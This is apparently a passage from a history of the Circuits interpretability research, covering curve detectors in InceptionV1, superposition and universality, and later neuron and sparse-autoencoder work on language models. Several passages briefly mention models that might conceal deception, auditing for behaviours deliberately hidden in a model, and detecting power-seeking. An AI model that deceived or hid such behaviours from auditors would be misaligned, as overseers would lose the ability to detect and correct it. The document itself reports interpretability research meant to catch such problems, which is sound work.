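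The other three kinds of evidence come from circuits. The main inputs to the ten neurons are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, mixed3a. The 5 × 5 grid of weights connecting an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation contains a curve of positive weights, surrounded by negative or near-zero weights. The later neuron adds up short pieces of curve at each point where a longer curve would pass. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. This may be why the neurons in mixed3b don't respond to curves turned by 180 degrees, while the earlier curve detectors respond to them weakly.

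The grids rotate with the orientation of the neuron. Olah's team called this equivariance, meaning that rotating the image has roughly the same effect as swapping one neuron in the family for another. This saves a lot of work, because explaining one curve detector mostly explains the other nine. The next layers combine these neurons into detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, which also fits the interpretation that they detect curves.

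For the seventh kind of evidence, Olah rebuilt the circuit by hand. His 2020 conference slides describe a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, without copying them from InceptionV1. The program followed the algorithm that the team had read from the trained network, in which detectors for short stripes combine into line detectors, line detectors into early curve detectors, and both of these into full curve detectors. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters. *Curve Circuits* compared the two sets of neurons on drawn curves, and the handmade neurons approximated InceptionV1's across a range of radii and orientations.

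The handmade neurons handled varied colors and textures less well than the natural ones, which also have many small weights whose role the team did not understand. Rebuilding neurons by hand is a demanding test of an explanation, and it showed that the proposed algorithm can detect clean curves. It did not show how much of the natural neurons' behavior on photographs the algorithm accounts for. The team had expected to need a week to understand the curve family but spent months on it.

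### Dog heads facing left and right

A circuit deeper in the network recognizes dog heads. InceptionV1 has to distinguish about a hundred dog breeds, and many of its neurons respond to parts of dogs. Over three layers, one pathway detects heads facing left and a mirrored pathway detects heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later neurons combine the two and respond to a head facing either way.

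The grids show where the parts have to be. For instance, the head detector excites a neuron for a head with a neck only on the side where the head belongs. The network could have reached a similar result by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, and the team was surprised that training had produced something more orderly. More direct connections also bypass both pathways, so this is only part of how the network detects dog heads.

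The team could test its interpretation of the circuit by changing the network. According to Olah's slides, the network misclassified animals facing right when the researchers removed its detector for a right-facing head and neck. This supports the claim that the neuron matters for recognizing animals facing that way. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the circuit, since removing a useful neuron would cause errors under many explanations of how the circuit works.

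### A car feature spread over dog neurons

Layer mixed4c has a neuron that detects cars much as the toy detector does, with windows at the top of its grid and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, where the researchers had expected another car detector.

They named this spreading of features over shared neurons superposition. It lets a layer hold more features than it has neurons, because a space with $n$ dimensions, one for each neuron, has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Cars and dogs seldom appear at the same place in a photograph. When only one of them is there, a later layer can tell which it is from the whole pattern of activations, even though no single neuron distinguishes them.

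Superposition offered an explanation for polysemantic neurons such as unit 55 of mixed4e, which responds to both cats and cars. The car circuit suggests that the network mixes cars with dogs even though it can separate them, because it first builds a neuron for cars alone. Olah and his coauthors presumed that sharing neurons frees others for more important tasks, but they had not tested this.

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, make weights much harder to interpret. A weight between a wheel detector and a car detector has one meaning. But if the earlier neuron responds to five unrelated things and the later one to another five, the weight between them connects 25 pairs of meanings. Training may have set that weight for just one pair, with side effects on the other 24 that different weights have to cancel, and the weight's value alone doesn't show whether this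 happened. *Zoom In* called polysemantic neurons "a major challenge for the circuits agenda" and expressed hope that researchers could either unfold them into pure features or train networks without them.

*Curve Detectors* noted gaps in the range of orientations that the ten curve neurons cover, and explained them partly by "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) studied the same layers with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a larger set. Some of these directions detected curves in orientations that no single neuron covered.

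One double curve neuron split mainly into three features, a detector for each of its two curves and another double curve detector. Gorton suspected that the remaining double feature was a failure of the method. When she trained the autoencoder with a stronger penalty on using many features at once, the double feature weakened and the single-curve features grew. Her paper gives examples, not a systematic survey, but the examples suggest that a neuron-by-neuron search had missed some curve detectors, the family the team had studied most closely. They also support the broader wording of the first claim, in which features are directions.

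### Do other networks learn the same things?

*Zoom In* described its evidence for universality as "anecdotal". The team had seen curve detectors in several image classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and some of the same low-level features in networks trained to recognize places instead of objects. Earlier researchers had found neurons with correlated activations in different networks, but a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would also be highly correlated without being the same feature. Olah and his coauthors wanted researchers to characterize features one by one in many networks, and then to show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

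*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) came closest to this standard within the thread. It describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth or coarse pattern on the other, such as where a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. The team had not expected such neurons. Their strongest inputs fall into two groups, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones. The fine group excites each detector on one side and inhibits it on the other, while the coarse group does the reverse. All the detectors use these same two groups, but each combines them in a different spatial arrangement. Of the twenty neurons in the next layer most strongly connected to these detectors, eight help find boundaries.

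The researchers found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. They also factorized the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a residual network, and found a fine-texture group and a coarse-texture group in each, in nearly symmetric arrangements. This result is evidence about circuits as well as features, but it covers only one simple family, in networks of broadly similar design that were all trained to classify photographs.

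Because rotated copies are so common in InceptionV1, Olah's team also predicted that a network designed to have rotated copies of neurons would learn the same families. The researchers trained one, loosely modeled on InceptionV1, in which half the neurons came in 16 orientations. It learned detectors for curves, boundaries and the direction of fur. The design guaranteed rotated copies but not which features would have them, so the match is informative, even though the team described the network's accuracy as abysmal.

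*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined a more distant architecture. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and exchange information between them, rather than relying on stacks of small sliding grids. The paper traced a curve detector in one of these models and found that it, too, was built from line detectors, by way of a simpler curve detector. This suggests that the route from lines to curves does not depend on the convolutional design, but it is a single case study, and the features are again low-level.

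The boldest version of the claim extends to brains. Animals' visual systems were already thought to contain curve detectors, so finding them in artificial networks too proved little. *Zoom In* argued that the evidence would be extremely strong if biologists discovered a feature that had first been found in artificial networks, and some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found something similar without looking for it, in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They had posted a first version, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, in 2023.

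Their method resembles feature visualization with a diversity term. They recorded thousands of neurons while mice viewed 5,100 photographs, and trained a network to predict the responses. For each neuron, they used this network to design 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while still exciting the neuron. They then showed the images to the same mice. On average, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the neuron's best image, so the designs also worked on real neurons.

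Many neurons divided their part of the visual field in two, with one part responding to almost any piece of a particular texture and the other needing a fixed pattern. In about 77% of the neurons, the textured part preferred finer detail. Ding and colleagues wrote that this "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors, but the parallel is less close than this suggests. When they filled objects and backgrounds with striped patterns, their model predicted that 39% of neurons would prefer boundaries marked by a difference in fineness alone, 22% by a difference in the stripes' orientation alone, and 38% by a combination. They also did not show that mouse neurons build the feature from a fine-texture group and a coarse-texture group. The result supports a weak form of universality of features and has no direct bearing on circuits.

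Olah's 2020 slides already mention networks trained to play Atari games as a counterexample to universality, because these networks seemed largely not to learn meaningful features. Evidence since then makes universality fairly credible for the early layers of networks trained on photographs. The thread offered no comparable test for dog heads or for the spreading of car features over dog neurons.

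### How much of InceptionV1 the thread explained

*Distill*'s page for the thread lists nine articles. Besides those on curves, high-low frequency detectors and equivariance, they include a taxonomy of all the neurons in the first five layers, a guide to displaying weights, and two studies of larger structures. One of these studies describes how similar neurons gather in the same branch where a layer divides into several, and the other describes horizontal bands in the weights of the final layer. The researchers had also planned a third article on curves, comparing them across networks, and a full analysis of the dog-head circuit. The page lists neither of these, nor any of the critical commentary the journal had invited.

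Coverage was therefore best in the layers closest to the input. Most of the neurons that the team did not understand well in 2020 were in the middle and late layers, where the network distinguishes one breed or object from another. None of the nine articles traced a classification from the pixels to a label. In his slides from that year, Olah wrote that no human understood any non-trivial neural network, and he challenged the field to fully understand one, with InceptionV1 as the obvious target. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) still listed understanding the network "on a zoomed out scale" as work to be done.

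## How researchers received the goal of full reverse engineering

AI safety researchers were among the first to respond to *Zoom In*. Hubinger, who had described Olah's views a few months earlier, thought its three claims were specific and testable enough to build a field on. If networks contain meaningful features and circuits, finding a new circuit is a scientific result.

Readers of his post were less sure. One asked whether anyone could interpret Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by a simple rule. Predicting a square one step ahead is easy, but the only obvious way to learn its state after a million steps is to run the simulation. Another reader answered that a trained network is different because it has learned from the world, which is full of regular structures such as trees and cars. Olah's project depends on something like this being true.

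A third commenter thought the success of residual networks counted against the claims. Each layer of such a network adds an adjustment to what it receives, and to this commenter a very deep stack of these layers seemed more like a continuous "massaging" of the data than steps a person could follow. The features that Olah's team found in a residual network were in its early layers, whereas the objection was about the effect of stacking many layers.

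The most persistent worry was that researchers might explain 95% of a network's weights while the other 5% contained something dangerous, such as a tendency to deceive. Hubinger doubted that anything so important would end up in that 5% by chance. He thought developers who understood 95% could steer training away from deception before the network learned to conceal it. Another reader suggested rebuilding the network from only the parts people understood and measuring how much worse it performed.

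Rohin Shah, who summarized alignment research in a weekly newsletter, was impressed by the articles on curves, especially the handmade circuit. He considered universality the most speculative of the three claims. He also wondered whether equivariance, the repetition of one neuron in many rotated copies, was specific to vision. This mattered because he estimated that equivariance had cut the work of understanding the curve circuit by a factor of about 50.

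### Could the method scale?

In his review of Hubinger's 2019 post, Daniel Filan noted that Olah's team had since published real findings about the inside of a network, but only by manually inspecting weights and neurons. He did not expect this method to scale. He also wanted to know how well the auditors had done in the team's auditing game. In a comment on the same post, Wei Dai had asked for a modest test, such as fully decompiling a network of 100 neurons. Goh replied that the team was already working through "a fairly sophisticated vision model".

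*Transparency and AGI safety*, an essay from January 2021, explained why reverse engineering would be hard to scale. Collecting example images for every neuron takes more work as the network and the dataset grow. Researchers could save effort by first finding tightly connected groups of neurons and then closely examining only the active groups. But that works only if the network is modular, and it could miss the combined effect of many small weights from outside the group. The essay proposed testing whether an explanation is complete by deleting the neurons it relies on. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that seems to detect black-and-white images because color detectors inhibit it. If that explanation is complete, deleting the color detectors should ruin the neuron's ability to pick out such images.

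In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah called the objection that circuits work might not scale to large models "very reasonable" and the approach's main downside. The largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He was still optimistic. He thought large models might be easier to understand in some respects, and that recurring motifs such as equivariance could simplify the work by an order of magnitude at a time. If the stakes were high enough, society might pay for a great deal of human labor. Researchers might also find larger structures, comparable to tissues in a body, that would let them answer safety questions directly or see where to look.

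None of these had closed the gap by then. A 50-fold saving, repeated once, still leaves a factor of more than a thousand, and Shah's question about whether language models have anything like equivariance was still open. Olah replied more generally that critics changed their standard after each success, and that a task can be very hard without being impossible.

### Were the claims falsifiable?

In October 2020, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, then at Facebook's AI laboratory, published a different criticism, arguing that interpretability research relied too much on intuition. In their view, a researcher sees a striking picture or a neuron that seems to stand for something, and accepts a satisfying explanation without stating what result would refute it. Their two case studies were saliency maps and the study of single neurons. They asked researchers to treat intuitions as a starting point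 for falsifiable hypotheses.

They had evidence that a network may not need a property that is easy to interpret. Earlier that year they had trained image classifiers with a penalty on class selectivity, the tendency of a neuron to respond to one category more than to others. In one network they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and in another, accuracy rose by more than two percentage points. These results show that a network can work without neurons devoted to single categories, but they are weaker evidence against Olah's claims, because a curve detector is useful for many categories and would score low on class selectivity anyway.

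*Zoom In* had also called for falsifiability, and the team's tests of the curve detectors largely met that standard. Most of the other neurons in InceptionV1 had only a label that somebody on the team found convincing. *Transparency and AGI safety* explained why such labels are hard to verify. We know that an output neuron of a digit classifier stands for "0" because an engineer gave it that label. Without the label, we could only observe that the neuron usually responds to zeros. Hidden neurons have no such labels, so researchers have no known correct answer to check their interpretations against.

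### From InceptionV1 to language models

Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 and helped to found Anthropic, where his new team studied the transformers behind language models. He kept the same goal there, and it came to be called mechanistic interpretability. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, quotes Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2021 defined mechanistic interpretability as attempting to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by transformers".

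People joined the field for different reasons. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Filan distinguished the hope of inspecting a finished model before release from the broader hope that understanding networks would improve the science of deep learning. In a recruitment notice in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah and four colleagues still called the field small, "although growing quite quickly".

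Polysemantic neurons were a much bigger problem in language models. In 2020 Olah's team had concluded that neurons were typically understandable. But Anthropic (2023), in a paper that listed Olah as its contact, wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". One of its two examples was an old one, the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

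Anthropic tried both remedies *Zoom In* had proposed. In 2022 it set out to train networks with fewer polysemantic neurons by changing the activation function. The share of neurons for which a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%, with no loss of performance. But the change seemed to make some other features harder to find.

The other remedy, unfolding the neurons, needed a better account of superposition, and Elhage, Olah and colleagues built toy models to get one. A toy model receives a list $x$ of $n$ artificial features, most of them zero at any moment, compresses it into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and tries to restore the original:

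$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\; W^{T}h + b)$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimize the total error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

If the features are usually present, the model keeps the $m$ most important and drops the rest. As features become rarer, it stores more of them in superposition, and a negative bias $b$ removes much of the resulting interference. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explained to a general audience how one such model fitted 400 features into 30 neurons. The toy models proved that training can produce superposition, but they could not show that superposition was why a particular neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cats and cars.

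The tool for unfolding was the sparse autoencoder, which Gorton also used on the curve detectors. It turns a layer's activations $a$ into a longer list of feature activations $f$ and back:

$$f = \max(0,\; W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d f + b_d$$

$$L = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The last term penalizes using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In 2023 Anthropic broke down the activity of the 512 neurons in a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, which people found much easier to interpret than the neurons. The next year it extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

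But an autoencoder is a trained network too, so the features it finds depend partly on its design. It can score well on the usual measures even when the language model has random weights and has learned nothing. In July 2024 Olah listed several remaining obstacles, including features the autoencoders missed, features spread over several layers, and the difficulty of getting from many small circuits to an understanding of the whole model.

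Anthropic returned to circuits in March 2025. Its researchers replaced the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku with about 30 million learned features and drew graphs of how the features influenced one another. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas activated features for saying "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento. The team reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Even those graphs omitted part of the computation, including how the model chose which earlier words to use, and the researchers needed hours to work through a short prompt.

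Each graph also describes a single prompt, so in this respect the method is closer to the 2018 attribution work than to the 2020 weight diagrams. The team did run a test like the one Hubinger's reader had suggested. When they replaced the neurons of a smaller language model with only the learned features, it chose the same next word as the original model about half the time.

### Giving up on the full version

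Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took these results as a reason to move quickly. In April 2025 he wrote that interpretability was in a race with the growing power of AI, and that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He compared the goal to a brain scan that could reveal deception or a desire for power before a model is released. This was essentially the auditing Olah had proposed in 2019, with a target date added.

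Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied the following month that the mechanistic approach was misguided. They argued mainly that a model with terabytes of weights may be impossible to compress into an explanation that is both short enough for a person to grasp and accurate enough to be useful. Scientists study weather and other complex systems by starting from large-scale patterns rather than single molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended doing the same with AI, by finding and controlling directions that represent concepts such as honesty. They also pointed to a decade of methods that had attracted excitement and then disappointed.

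In 2019 Olah imagined reverse-engineered code as long as the Linux kernel, which no single person understands completely but many people can inspect. The compression argument is therefore stronger against the goal of one person understanding a whole model than against the goal of building a library of documented parts. It still matters for safety, because somebody has to draw a conclusion about the whole model from those parts.

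In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple classifiers at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team was led by Neel Nanda, who had earlier worked with Olah at Anthropic. By December it had dropped ambitious reverse engineering as its main aim, for practical reasons. It would instead start from a concrete safety problem, choose a task on which it could measure progress, and use the simplest method that worked, whether or not that method revealed a mechanism.

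Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal of full reverse engineering the same week. He argued that people who know how a system works can anticipate failures that no existing test covers, and that the field was still making progress. His team had trained small language models in which nearly all weights were zero, and the circuits it found for simple tasks were compact enough to read in full. This was evidence that a network can be made readable, although such models are much less efficient than ordinary ones.

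Olah's position in 2021 was compatible with both camps. He told 80,000 Hours that the best outcome would be to understand everything inside a powerful system. Failing that, researchers might understand one important part, such as whether the model was currently being manipulative. If they couldn't do that either, they might catch some problems with some probability, or at least learn how common problems were becoming. DeepMind's researchers aim for these lesser outcomes and no longer treat complete understanding as the way to reach them.

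### Back to single neurons

In 2026 several groups questioned the assumption behind most of the work since 2022, that neurons mix too many concepts to be studied directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of a language model's own neurons could have as few parts as circuits made of autoencoder features. This finding removes one reason for training an autoencoder first.

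The sharpest challenge came from Cammarata, a member of Olah's old team. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he withdrew the example that had introduced superposition, a car feature spread over dog neurons. He and Olah had found it in 2019 and assumed that later neurons recovered the car from the combination, but Cammarata reported that none does. He considered the circuit ordinary generalization and knew of no other published example with the right structure.

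He blamed InceptionV1's unreadable late layers on its architecture and on weak tools. When he retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. The result supports the 2020 hope that a vision network could be understandable throughout. It also means that "typically understandable" overstated how understandable the late layers were in the original network, which was the one the team was studying.

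Cammarata then looked at Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles, and estimated from preliminary audits that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In his view, much of what looks like a mixture is growth from one meaning to a neighboring one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. Cammarata calls them a rough pointer, and a critic could fairly say that a flexible enough idea of relatedness would make any neuron appear to have one main job.

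A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), addressed part of this by testing whether descriptions of neurons could predict their activations. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. From a description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, though the comparison was with random text, which is easy to rule out. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage. They also found that setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

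In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. They read the contributions with a technique that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words, developed from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One neuron in a Llama model responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but in both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist.

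In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still add one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others, so this does not show that neurons have single meanings. Facts were spread over many neurons, as earlier researchers had found, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

Superposition may still occur elsewhere in the network despite these results. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to share space in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to, because the need for compression is greatest there. Linsefors does not expect features to share space among the neurons, because interference would disrupt the computation.

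Even if every neuron were perfectly clear, someone who wanted to follow all the relevant ones would have more to read in a larger model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models and counted how many neurons each model needed for each word or word fragment it processed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number rose with size in all four families of conventional design. Tigges and colleagues plan to have AI agents do the reading, which answers Filan's objection to manual inspection only if the agents' descriptions are reliable.

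The inputs researchers test also matter. testingthewaters pointed out that the original motive for reverse engineering was to anticipate harmful behavior in unfamiliar situations, and that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the new findings hold for those laboratories' unpublished architectures.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) is the most direct test of usefulness so far. Neurons chosen by their apparent meaning detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. This exercise is a version of the game Olah's team was playing in 2019.
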